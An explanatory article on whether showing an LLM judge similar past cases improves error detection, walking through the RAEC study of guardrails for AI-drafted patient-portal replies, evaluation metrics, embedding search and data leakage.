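# Retrieval-augmented LLM judges: does showing a judge similar past cases improve error detection?

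## What an LLM judge is and what a retrieved past case adds

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that is instructed to grade another model's output or find errors in it. Developers use LLM judges to compare systems, and some also use them as guardrails, which automatically flag or block an output before it reaches the user. In the simplest setup, the judge receives its instructions and the case, meaning one input and the output to be judged. A retrieval-augmented judge also receives material that a search program has fetched for that case, such as similar past cases and what people did about them.

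Patient messaging shows why someone might try this. Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through a web portal, and some have a language model draft the replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

Suppose a patient writes that she started lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, ten days ago and now has a dry cough, and she wonders whether to worry. The draft reply tells her that a dry cough is a common side effect, that it is rarely dangerous, and that her doctor can switch her to another tablet. All of this is true, but the draft doesn't warn her that lisinopril occasionally makes the lips, tongue or face swell, which is an emergency. Clinicians call such a warning a safety-net instruction.

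A judge working alone might catch the omission, since a capable model has been trained on text about lisinopril. It might also pass the draft, because nothing in it is wrong and the instructions don't specify how much warning this clinic expects. Suppose the search program then adds five earlier messages about coughs and new blood-pressure tablets, each with the reply that a clinician sent. Four of the five replies mention swelling, which gives the judge something to compare the draft with. But if all five replies also give the nurse line's number, the judge may flag the draft for leaving it out, even though nobody needed it.

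Omissions are a natural place to look for a benefit from retrieved cases, because a reader can notice that something is missing only by already knowing that it belongs. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports this difficulty for human reviewers, and LLM judges seem to share it. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes an experiment in which five models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts' label 95.4% of the time on whether an answer contained inappropriate or incorrect content, but only 68.2% of the time on whether content was missing. The higher figure may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because serious faults were rare in that set, and a judge that always picks the same category scores well when nearly all answers belong in it.

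### What the judge receives and returns

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the judge as a function:

(result, explanation, feedback) = Judge(type, criteria, item, references)

The type sets whether the judge looks at one item alone, compares two, or ranks a list. The criteria are the standards it should apply, and the item is the text under judgment. References are optional; a typical one is a model answer to the same question. The judge outputs a result, an explanation that justifies it, and feedback that suggests fixes.

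The result can be a score, a preference or a label. A sample scoring prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks the judge to write out its reasoning, then give a number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For a preference, the judge reads two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Some judges return both a label and a score. Those in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human-rights questions, mark each answer as aligned or misaligned and rate it from 1 to 9. These formats are not interchangeable. According to the survey, a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side.

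A guardrail checks a single draft and has no other draft to compare it with, and a score of 6 alone would not show the clinician what to fix. Error labels suit the job better. The judge returns a label such as "missed safety-net instruction", or an empty list if it finds no errors.

People use LLM judges mainly because expert review is slow. In one project that Genovese and colleagues describe, clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from the hospital summaries of 100 patients, or about seven minutes per statement. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a judge took 22 seconds per clinical summary, compared with 600 for a human evaluator.

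LLM judges are fast, but their accuracy is uneven. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge of answers to patients' questions about surgery agreed with physicians in 93.1% of cases. The judge and the physicians used the same explicit scheme to sort answers into four categories. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* cautions that agreement may change with the task, the model, the prompt and the criteria. A second LLM judge cannot establish whether the first is right, because two judges can share a bias and make the same mistake, as DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) note in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. An LLM judge's verdicts therefore have to be checked against people's verdicts, known as reference labels.

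### Precedents, rated examples and documents

A search program can give an LLM judge three kinds of material, which the literature often calls by the same name. A precedent is a past input with the answer a person gave, such as an old patient message and the clinician's reply, but no verdict on the answer's quality. A rated example is a past output with a human verdict attached, such as an old AI draft that a physician marked "missed safety-net instruction". A document, such as a drug leaflet, a guideline or a page of the patient's own chart, supplies facts. Only precedents and rated examples are past cases. Eval-RAG, the method of Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *Retrieval-based Evaluation for LLMs*, uses documents. It gives an LLM judge of Korean divorce-law answers the relevant statute or court ruling, so that the judge can check the law instead of recalling it.

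The main thing a precedent could add to a judge's instructions is local practice. Nobody writes down every convention of a clinic, such as which side effects its doctors always mention or which questions they send to the pharmacist, but the conventions show in the replies. However, a precedent records what a clinician sent, perhaps in a hurry, which may not be what the clinician should have sent. It also doesn't show how to distinguish a deficient reply from one that is merely shorter than usual.

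A rated example does show where somebody drew that line. If a physician looked at an earlier draft with no swelling warning and marked it as an error, the judge learns how strictly to read the word "omission" in its instructions. If the physician let it pass, the judge learns that as well. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, make the general argument for learning from decisions: written rules use imprecise language, people read them differently, and the norms of a group often go unrecorded. They tested this on the moderation of Reddit comments and on ratings of toxic posts. LLMs that worked from similar past decisions matched the group's own verdicts more often than LLMs that worked from written guidelines, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points, with significant gains in four of five groups. Those gains appeared only when the past decisions determined the outcome, and not when the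 decision-maker was free to depart from them. (Chen and Zhang call these decisions precedents, in the legal sense. Since each one carries a verdict, they are rated examples.)

Other results are less encouraging. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes several attempts to teach a judge the human standard by putting a few graded examples in its prompt. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) tested this by giving the judge one example for each possible label, chosen from cases where the human raters agreed. The judge's agreement with people barely changed in most tests, but there were exceptions, such as one Claude model whose agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.57%. Genovese and colleagues report similarly mixed results in medicine. Examples made GPT-4o and some other models worse at grading clinical summaries,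 but in a different project, examples reduced the average error of a GPT-4o judge of medical answers from 1.20 to 0.94 points on a scale of 0 to 3. Written scoring guidelines reduced the error more, to 0.62.

So graded examples do not reliably help. A fixed set may contain nothing relevant to the draft being judged. Retrieval should fix this, but it could have side effects. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, separated the facts of a past case from the decision recorded for it. Their models approved or denied requests, such as refunds, under a written policy, rather than judging another model's output. The researchers chose requests on which one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wavered. They showed it three near-copies of each request and changed only the decisions recorded for the copies. Switching those decisions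 from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points.

When the near-copies were shown without their decisions, their facts had the opposite effect. The model approved requests 26.2 percentage points less often when the near-copies deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker by comparison. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so it was not simply a correction of lenient decisions.

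The experiment does not establish that LLM judges behave in the same way. If they do, a rated example would pull the verdict toward its own label, while five careful replies from clinicians, with no verdicts attached, would make an ordinary draft look less thorough by comparison. Either effect might move the judge closer to the physicians or further away, which is a good reason to test precedents and rated examples separately.

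### How a program finds a similar case

Searching for shared words works badly because one patient may write "dry cough" and another "this tickle in my throat won't stop". Most of the systems discussed here use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model computes from a text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the arrows for similar texts point in nearly the same direction.

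Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up. The program multiplies the lists together number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For example, if each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the texts would be close. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the texts would have nothing in common by this measure. The highest possible value is 1, when the arrows point the same way.

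To find precedents, the program embeds every patient message in the archive of past cases in advance. When a new message arrives, the program embeds it too, ranks the old messages by their cosine similarity to it, and returns the top few with the replies they received. The replies don't affect the ranking. Chen and Zhang treat this similarity as a reasonable stand-in for relevance. A stronger claim would be hard to support, because two patients may ask in almost identical words whether they can take ibuprofen but need different replies if one of them has kidney disease.

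### Counting hits and misses

Suppose clinicians read 200 drafts and find an error in 40, and a judge then reads the same drafts. The numbers are invented.

| | Clinicians found an error | Clinicians found no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the draft | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Judge did not flag it | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the judge finds: 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of sound drafts that it leaves alone: 140 of 160, or 87.5%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors: 30 of 50, or 60%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in a single number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

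F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 0.67

The false omission rate is the share of unflagged drafts that contain an error, here 10 of 150, or 6.7%. This matters a lot for a guardrail because people are tempted to send unflagged drafts without reviewing them. For comparison, a judge that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of 20%, because 20% of all the drafts contain an error.

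Precision and the false omission rate also depend on how common errors are, so they can change even when the judge gets no better or worse. Suppose a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity reviews 200 drafts from a clinic where only 8 contain an error. It finds 6 of the 8 and wrongly flags 24 sound drafts. Precision drops from 60% to 20%, while the false omission rate improves from 6.7% to 1.2%.

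### The question as an experiment

With these measures, researchers can test whether similar past cases help by running the same model on the same drafts twice. The baseline judge gets only its instructions, while the second run adds similar past cases to those instructions. Researchers then score both runs against the human reference labels. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison at Stanford in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, using up to five past messages and the clinicians' replies.

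Showing a judge past cases can improve some measures and worsen others. For example, the judge in the table might flag 80 drafts instead of 50 after seeing past cases, with errors in 34 of the 80. It would then miss 6 errors instead of 10, so sensitivity would rise from 75% to 85% and the false omission rate would fall from 6.7% to 5%. But precision would fall from 60% to 42.5%, and F1 from 0.67 to 0.57. A clinic most worried about missed warnings might accept the extra false alarms, but probably shouldn't if its staff have already begun to click past the flags.

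## The direct test on AI-drafted replies to patients

In the summer of 2023, Stanford Health Care ran a pilot in which GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' portal messages, using the message, a few items from the patient's record and the last clinic note. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians through the five-week pilot. When a draft was available, clinicians could start from it or from a blank reply, and on average they chose the draft 20% of the time. They reported less mental strain than before the pilot but spent about as long on their messages. Of their 11 comments about the drafts' length, 8 were negative. Garcia and colleagues also pointed out that there was no reference standard for what a good reply to a patient should contain.

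Chen and colleagues later built an automatic check for such drafts, called Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking (RAEC), and tested it with and without precedents. The study appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing.

### The messages and the list of errors

Chen and colleagues started with 246,588 message threads from Stanford's patient portal, covering October 2024 to January 2025. After removing system messages, duplicates and incomplete threads, they had 146,681 triplets, each a single exchange containing the patient's message, the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent. The triplets came from 11 specialties, including family medicine, oncology and gastroenterology.

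The researchers set aside a random sample of 1,000 triplets to build a list of possible errors and drew another 1,570 to test the judge. Both samples had the same mix of specialties as the archive.

To build the list of error codes, physicians and researchers who had studied AI drafts first wrote down the faults they knew of and sorted them into 6 domains, 27 subdomains and 37 codes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini then labelled the errors in the drafts from the 1,000 triplets, one triplet at a time, and proposed a new code when no existing one fitted. This added 13 codes. A physician reviewed the result, removed duplicates and split codes that were too broad, and the team coded another 100 messages by hand. The final list has 5 domains, 24 subdomains and 59 codes.

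The domains are clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, accessibility, bias and stigmatization, and privacy and security. The codes are much more specific. "Missed Safety Net Instructions" would cover the missing swelling warning in the lisinopril draft. Other codes include "Incorrect Patient Name in Greeting", "Lack of Empathy" and "Message Too Short". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 messages were too few to cover everything. Some rare but clinically important codes had few or no examples.

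### How the judge works

The judge has two stages. In the first, it receives the patient's message, the draft, and information from the patient's record, such as the department, the last note, and the earlier messages in the thread. It decides whether the draft contains any error. If it finds one, it writes a short summary and explains its reasoning.

The second stage runs only if the judge has found an error. The judge then receives the definitions of all the domains, subdomains and codes, and returns the codes that apply, with a confidence score and a justification. For the lisinopril draft, it might write in the first stage that the reply omits a warning about swelling, then classify this in the second as "Missed Safety Net Instructions". If it found no error in the first stage, the draft would pass without the judge seeing the list of codes, including the one that might have led it to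 check for a warning.

Chen and colleagues never name the judge model. They mention o3-mini only as the model that helped build the list of errors. This makes it harder to repeat the study or to guess whether a current model would benefit as much, since a stronger judge might need precedents less or might use them better.

Chen and colleagues call the version with precedents the "enhanced" guardrail. In it, a search program gives the judge up to five precedents. The program filters the archive by physician, department and specialty, then ranks what remains by cosine similarity. A physician who checked 56 of these searches found most of the results helpful. The precedents serve as background, and the instructions don't ask the judge to quote them, imitate them or compare the draft with them directly. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

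Filtering by physician could matter a lot, because clinicians answer the same message differently. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected three expert replies to each of 40 partly synthetic patient messages. They estimated that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would save only 24% of the editing. A judge shown a colleague's past reply might therefore assess a draft against that colleague's habits instead of the physician's own. Reference labels from a single physician should be treated with caution for the same reason.

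### Agreement with the physician

A board-certified physician reviewed 100 of the 1,570 messages, along with the drafts and the patients' records, and marked every error on the list that applied. Chen and colleagues chose these 100 to include equal numbers of drafts with and without an automatic flag, so flagged drafts are much more common in this sample than among the 1,570.

The main measure was concordance, the share of messages for which the judge and the physician assigned exactly the same set of labels. Messages that neither labeled counted as matches, and a single extra or missing label counted as a mismatch. Chen and colleagues calculated concordance separately for codes, subdomains and domains. For example, if the physician marked a draft "Missed Safety Net Instructions" and the judge marked it "Missed Escalation of Care", they would disagree on the code but agree on the domain,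 because both are errors of clinical reasoning.

| Measure, on 100 messages | Baseline judge | Judge with precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance on error codes | 33% | 50% |
| Concordance on subdomains | 35% | 50% |
| Concordance on domains | 45% | 56% |
| Sensitivity for error codes | 29.4% | 57.8% |
| Precision for error codes | 22.7% | 44.0% |
| F1 for error codes | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| F1 for subdomains | 0.333 | 0.531 |
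| F1 for domains | 0.515 | 0.618 |

The judge with precedents did better on every line. To check that the gains in concordance were not just luck, Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the messages that one version got right and the other got wrong. It gave p-values of 0.0002 for codes, 0.0007 for subdomains and 0.037 for domains. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if precedents really made no difference.)

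Across the 100 messages, the physician assigned 102 error codes. The baseline judge found 30 of them and reported another 102 that the physician had not assigned. With precedents, the judge found 59 and reported 75 that the physician had not assigned. A judge can't improve on both counts just by becoming stricter or more lenient. Even with precedents, the judge was still far from reliable. It missed 43 of the physician's 102 codes, and more than half of the codes it reported were wrong by the physician's standard.

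The judge's sensitivity nearly doubled for codes but rose only from 57.5% to 64.4% for domains. The baseline judge often seems to have identified the right domain but chosen the wrong code within it. Precedents may therefore have helped more with classifying errors than with detecting them.

The number of flagged messages fits this reading. The physician found at least one error in 57 of the 100 messages, the baseline judge in 43, and the judge with precedents in 36. Sensitivity is measured per error code, and one message can have several codes, so it could rise even as fewer messages were flagged. But a clinic that sends unflagged drafts without review would care about how many messages with errors go unflagged. That number would be at least 21 for the judge with precedents and at least 14 for the baseline judge.

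### Which errors the judge reported

The physician and the judge tended to flag different kinds of errors. The table shows the number of messages in which each found at least one error of a given kind.

| Domain | Baseline judge | Judge with precedents | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Communication quality and readability | 37 | 32 | 16 |
| Bias and stigmatization | 5 | 4 | 2 |
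| Privacy and security | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Accessibility | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With or without precedents, the judge cited problems with communication in most of the messages it flagged, while the physician did so in fewer than a third. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may be more attuned to clinical nuance and LLMs may be better at spotting differences of style. Alternatively, the physician may have noticed the same features of style but not considered them errors. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the judge often called straightforward instructions ambiguous or conflicting. Precedents also led to more privacy flags, all of them false by the physician's standard, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

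The run on all 1,570 messages better shows how precedents would change the judge's everyday behaviour. The baseline judge flagged 350 messages and reported 1,170 errors. With precedents, it flagged 307 and reported 1,025 errors. Chen and colleagues take the drop as a sign of fewer false alarms. The results on the 100 labelled messages make this plausible, but the physician didn't review the other 1,470, so the drop could also mean that the judge missed more real errors.

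Most of the drop came from one code, "Ambiguous or Conflicting Instructions", which made up 28% of the baseline judge's reports and 22.7% of its reports with precedents. If these are shares of all reported errors, the code fell from about 328 reports to about 233, roughly two-thirds of the whole decrease. This is probably a real improvement, because the physician also used the code far less often than the judge did. The judge may have stopped flagging brief instructions as unclear because the precedents showed real clinicians giving similar ones.

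Three of the other common codes took up a larger share of the reports:

- "Lack of Empathy" rose from 6.7% to 8.6%.
- "Message Too Short" rose from 5.8% to 7.9%.
- "Misinterpretation of Clinical Query" rose from 6.3% to 7.4%.

The last of these hardly changed in number, from about 74 reports to about 76, because the total had shrunk. The increases were a little larger for empathy (about 10 reports) and length (about 13).

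Chen and colleagues think that the extra flags for empathy and length may reflect how clinicians wrote the retrieved replies. The change in length is puzzling because clinicians in the 2023 pilot complained that the drafts were too wordy, and one said that a draft was almost a whole letter where a short sentence would have done. If the retrieved replies were that brief, they should have made the drafts look long. Perhaps the drafts had become shorter by late 2024, or the search tended to return unusually full replies. Without human labels for these messages, it isn't possible to say whether the added flags were justified.

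Workflow violations are more important for testing whether precedents help. A draft might tell a patient to phone the front desk about something the clinic handles through the portal. Unwritten local rules like this are the main thing precedents could add to a judge's instructions, so the benefit should be easiest to see in these violations.

The physician marked many more workflow violations than the judge did, and Chen and colleagues call them "a notable blind spot". The retrieved replies sometimes showed the relevant workflow, but even then the judge didn't always catch the violation, possibly because its instructions didn't tell it to compare the draft with the precedents. Chen and colleagues also write in their abstract that retrieval improved detection of workflow problems. These statements could both be true if detection improved but remained poor, but they don't publish the results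 for individual codes needed to check this.

### Drafts that clinicians used and drafts they discarded

Chen and colleagues also found that clinicians had used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts. The judge with precedents reported 36 errors in the used drafts (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 discarded drafts (0.69 per draft).

Chen and colleagues had expected clinicians to use better drafts more often, and they regard the result as an essential sanity check. It is mildly reassuring, because finding more faults in the drafts that clinicians kept would have cast doubt on the judge. But clinicians may prefer to use drafts for simple questions, where there is less to get wrong. The researchers also made this comparison only when the judge was shown precedents. The baseline judge might have produced the same result, so the comparison doesn't show that precedents helped.

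They also expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but overlook subtle clinical errors. Obvious flaws were rarer in the drafts that clinicians used than in those they discarded. "Incomplete Response to Patient Query" was 8.0 percentage points less common, "Lack of Empathy" 4.0 points, data from the wrong patient 2.4 points, and the wrong name in the greeting 2.3 points.

A few subtler errors were more common in the used drafts. The increase was 1.1 points for missed escalation of care, 0.9 for departures from clinical guidelines, 0.4 for missed safety-net instructions and 0.3 for omitted differential diagnoses (other conditions that could explain the symptoms). Chen and colleagues say this confirmed their intuition, and note that omissions are hard for busy clinicians to catch because catching them requires thinking beyond what the patient asked.

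This explanation is sensible, but these numbers can't support it. There were only 132 used drafts, with 36 errors among them, so one error more or less would change a figure by at least three-quarters of a percentage point, which is more than the difference for safety-net instructions or differential diagnoses. The labels also came from the judge, which had missed many of the errors the physician found.

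### The authors' conclusions and what remains open

The comparison supports the claim that, on these 100 messages, the judge's error codes came closer to one physician's when it saw precedents. Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that retrieving local context was "critically important" to the judge's performance. Because sensitivity and precision both rose, they expect such a guardrail to prevent more harm while giving clinicians fewer false alarms to review. They also describe RAEC as a robust and scalable way to reduce clinical risk. Calling it robust overstates the evidence, since the judge still missed over two-fifths of the codes the physician assigned and has not yet been used in a live clinic.

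The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. The search uses a general-purpose embedding model, and they suggest trying one adapted to medicine or combining embeddings with a search for shared words. The search also treats each patient message as a single block. If a patient asks about a rash, a refill and a test result in one message, the precedents may match none of the three questions well. Splitting the message by topic and searching for each part separately might help.

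In the published version, Chen and colleagues add two points that were not in their September 2025 preprint. The first is that the validation relied on a single physician. They plan to recruit more reviewers and measure how much those reviewers agree. The second is that the present system is meant for human review, though they eventually want it to check live drafts and send its findings back to the model that writes them.

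The study has other limitations. Chen and colleagues didn't give the judge randomly chosen past messages as a control, so the gain may not come from similarity. They embedded the entire archive, including the test messages, and don't say whether the search excluded the clinician's own reply to the message under review. The judge's flags helped determine which drafts the physician saw. Some of the concordance comes from messages in which neither the judge nor the physician marked anything, but the paper doesn't report how much. All the messages came from one health system.

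## Building the archive and retrieving similar cases

### Choosing and cleaning the cases

A hospital with a messaging portal already has many precedents, because every answered message is one. Rated examples take more work to produce, since a clinician has to read each old draft and decide whether it contains an error. Precedents are therefore easier to start with, and Chen and colleagues used them for RAEC.

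They also had the AI draft for each archived message but didn't show it to the judge. Including it would let the judge see what the clinician changed. But clinicians discarded most of the drafts, and a discarded draft isn't necessarily faulty.

A stored case can also record how an answer failed. In *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, Yin and Leake (2026) gave models a growing memory while they answered multiple-choice exam questions. Each case held the question, the model's answer, whether it was right and, if it was wrong, the model's explanation of the mistake. In a second version, the model got another try after a wrong answer, and the memory kept only cases that ended in a right one. With the small model gpt-4.1-nano, accuracy on history questions was 82.1% without memory, 85.0% with every case and 83.7% with successes only. But on mathematics, the successes-only version did better (90.7%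 against 87.4%). Yin and Leake suggest that dropping the failures may sometimes remove useful cases. For a judge that looks for errors, an archive of rated examples needs both faulty and sound drafts to show where clinicians set the boundary between them.

The archive then needs cleaning. Chen and colleagues treated messages as duplicates only if both the text and the timestamp matched, so a message that a patient sent twice, an hour apart, would apparently remain in the archive as two entries. Removing signatures and standard footers also helps, because they make unrelated messages look alike, as does replacing patients' names, which could confuse a judge that checks greetings. Replies that follow an outdated policy or began as AI drafts are harder to spot.

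### Embedding and filtering

Chen and colleagues embedded 220,739 messages with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose model that turns each text into 768 numbers. Other models may work better. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) retrieved past examples to help models find and correct errors in clinical notes. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did better than all-mpnet-base-v2 and two medical embedding models, BioClinicalBERT and SapBERT, so the medically adapted embeddings that Chen and colleagues want to try may not help. But Ahmed and colleagues compared the embeddings by the quality of the corrected sentences, not by how many errors the models found, so a builder should repeat the comparison with the measure that matters for the judge.

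Ahmed and colleagues also compared cosine similarity with the dot product, which skips the division by the arrows' lengths, and chose cosine. If an embedding model scales every arrow to length 1, the two give the same ranking.

RAEC's filter by physician, department and specialty keeps the precedents close to local practice, but it can leave very few of them. The archive covers about three months, so a part-time physician might have only fifty exchanges in it. The five nearest to a question about a cough might then include two about knee pain, because the program returns the nearest messages even when they aren't similar.

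One remedy is to set a minimum similarity and, when too few of the physician's own messages meet it, widen the search to the department and then the specialty. If that still yields only two good precedents, the judge should probably see only those two, because unrelated examples can do harm. *DA-RAC* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found that random examples made one of its two judges less accurate than it was with no examples.

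### Similar messages, different errors

Searching by the patient's message finds cases where patients asked about the same thing, but the draft replies may contain different errors. For example, two patients may both ask about a cough while taking lisinopril, but one draft may leave out the warning about swelling while the other greets the patient by the wrong name.

Researchers who use language models to correct grammar have studied this problem. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation based In-Context Demonstrations Retrieval for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, gave models a sentence to correct along with eight past examples. Examples chosen because their sentences were similar usually helped only slightly more than random ones, and sometimes less. On Russian text, the model DeepSeek 2.5 scored 43.59 with random examples and 40.59 with similar ones. (The score is F0.5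 on a scale of 0 to 100, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision.)

Li and colleagues then had the model do an initial check of the sentence and explain any errors it suspected. They used this explanation to search for past sentences whose errors had similar explanations. This method usually beat searching for similar sentences, though often by less than one point.

In *Encode Errors*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) got larger gains by searching with the model's internal activity. They measured how this activity differed between words the model corrected and words it copied, then used the main patterns in that difference to find similar errors. On one English test, a Llama 3.1 model scored 48.17 with examples chosen by sentence similarity and 53.75 with examples chosen by internal activity. The method only works with models whose internal activity can be inspected.

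Clinical errors, such as omitting the swelling warning for lisinopril, depend more on the topic than grammatical errors such as misplaced commas do. Searching by the patient's message should therefore work fairly well for omissions and bad advice, but poorly for wrong names, tone problems, or data from another patient's chart.

Searching with the draft as well makes sense when the archive contains rated examples, because the new draft can resemble an old one that had the same fault. *AgentAuditor* (2025), a judge of AI agents' behaviour, searches with the whole record of what the agent was asked and what it did. With an archive of precedents, this approach could backfire, because a draft with no swelling warning will tend to bring up past replies that also lack one, and the omission will look normal to the judge.

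Wu and colleagues search by the input alone for another reason. As a precaution against leakage, they keep the answers under judgment from influencing which examples the judge sees. This is stricter than necessary because the judge reads those answers anyway, so only the verdict has to stay out of the search.

RAEC's two stages would allow a compromise, in which the program uses the error summary that the first stage already writes to find rated examples of similar errors before the second stage assigns a code. This might improve classification, but it couldn't help with errors that the first stage missed. It might also make the judge too likely to confirm the suspected error. Li and colleagues' design offers some protection against this because it always shows the model four correct sentences alongside four faulty ones.

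Messages that raise several concerns are harder to match. Suppose messages about rashes have the embedding (1, 0) and messages about refills have (0, 1). A message about both might have an embedding near (1, 1). Its cosine similarity would be about 1 with other messages about both, but only about 0.71 with a message about just one. If the archive contains few combined messages, small differences in wording will determine whether the five precedents cover the rash, the refill or both.

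Splitting the message by topic, as Chen and colleagues suggest, would avoid this, but retrieving five precedents for each of three concerns would put fifteen in the prompt. Peng and colleagues retrieve four examples for each error the model detects in a sentence and none if the sentence looks correct, with an average of eight. A clinic could allocate precedents similarly. It should still show each clinician's reply whole, because one sentence may answer two concerns.

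### How many cases to show, and in what order

Chen and colleagues set a limit of five precedents and don't report testing any other. Ahmed and colleagues chose their limit using validation data (cases set aside for adjusting the system), and all their scores peaked at ten examples. Their ten retrieved examples used only 11% more text than ten random ones, and each case took 1.6 seconds. A better reason than length or speed to keep the list short is that each added case is less similar to the one being judged than the case before it.

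The order of the retrieved cases may matter less. In *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025) gave a small Llama model passages to help it answer questions, and reversing the order of the passages made little difference. Earlier studies they describe found that models use material at the beginning or end of a prompt better than material in the middle. Wu and colleagues sort their examples by similarity, and also describe repeating the closest ones or printing their weights. With five short precedents, it takes little compute to try both orders on validation data and see which works better.

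The prompt should make it hard to confuse old cases with the new one. It can label the old cases as past exchanges with other patients, give their dates, and state that nobody has rated the replies. Extra detail can hurt, so Li and colleagues leave the error explanations out of the final prompt because long ones can make the corrections worse.

### Leakage

Leakage means that the judge sees the answer to the case it is judging. A guardrail in live use can't see the clinician's reply to a new message, because nobody has written it yet. In a test on old messages, that reply is already in the archive, and the search may return it. Leakage can happen in several ways:

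| What the search returns | What it gives away | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The test message itself | The reply that the clinician sent | Exclude the message's own thread |
| Another copy of the message | The same reply, or one much like it | Compare the texts and exclude near-copies |
| A later message in the same thread | A hint, such as "thanks for telling me about the swelling" | Exclude the whole thread |
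| Later messages from other patients | Practices that didn't exist yet, such as a new nurse line | Use only replies sent before the test message arrived |

Chen and colleagues leave it unclear whether RAEC's search excluded the test messages. If it didn't, each test message would normally have been its own top result, because a text has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself and a message always matches its own physician, department and specialty. The judge would then have seen the clinician's actual reply alongside the draft.

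This would probably exaggerate the benefit of precedents. If the clinician's reply included a swelling warning, the judge would only have to notice that the draft didn't. The reply would often reveal the same omission as the reference label, even though the two are separate. The baseline judge had no such help. Part of RAEC's improvement could therefore come from leakage, and that part would disappear in live use.

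The researchers kept a thread identifier and a date for each message, so they could have excluded threads and later messages. The dates matter because the researchers sampled test messages at random from the whole period. If messages arrived at a steady rate, about half the archive would be newer than the average test message.

A builder can split the data at a fixed date, for example with messages from October to mid-December in the archive and messages from January in the test set. Or the judge can retrieve from everything sent before each test message, which is closer to live use but leaves little to retrieve for the earliest messages. Neither method removes earlier copies of a test message. A live judge could use those copies too, so they don't give it an unrealistic advantage, but a test full of them is a poor measure of how the judge handles new questions.

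The simplest protection is to keep the archive and the test cases separate from the start. Ahmed and colleagues built their archive only from the training portion of their dataset. This separation is harder with only a handful of rated examples. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which used LLM judges to assess explanations of court decisions, took a leave-one-out approach. The judge saw an expert's assessments for four documents and was tested on the fifth. Leaving out the whole document is important because the assessment of one explanation may reveal the assessment of another explanation of the same case.

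Keeping test cases out of the archive doesn't prevent every leak. Wu and colleagues put 70% of their data in the archive and tested on the other 30%. But each case asks which of two answers people preferred, and in their dataset the correct label is always 0. Any example the search returns therefore shows the judge the right label for the test case. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that always answering 0 would score 100%.

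A builder can catch many leaks by recording the similarity between each test message and its top result, then reading every match above about 0.95. The builder can also rerun the judge with strict exclusions. If most of the improvement disappears, leakage is a likely explanation.

### Testing the search before the judge

If precedents don't help a judge, the search may have returned the wrong ones, so it helps to test the search first. In Chen and colleagues' test, a physician reviewed 56 randomly chosen searches, each with five precedents (280 in total). The physician judged whether each search's results were useful and ranked its five precedents by helpfulness.

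Chen and colleagues report that 48 of the 56 searches (85.7%) returned helpful results. They don't give a margin of error, but the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate one for a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 93%. The search might therefore fail for as many as one message in four.

Chen and colleagues don't make entirely clear what the physician counted. They write that the physician scored each set of five as a whole, but they also define the measure as the average share of retrieved messages marked helpful. Both fit the result, because 240 of 280 messages is also 85.7%. If the physician scored whole sets, one search in seven was unhelpful. If the physician scored individual messages, the average search returned four or five helpful ones, and every search may have returned at least one.

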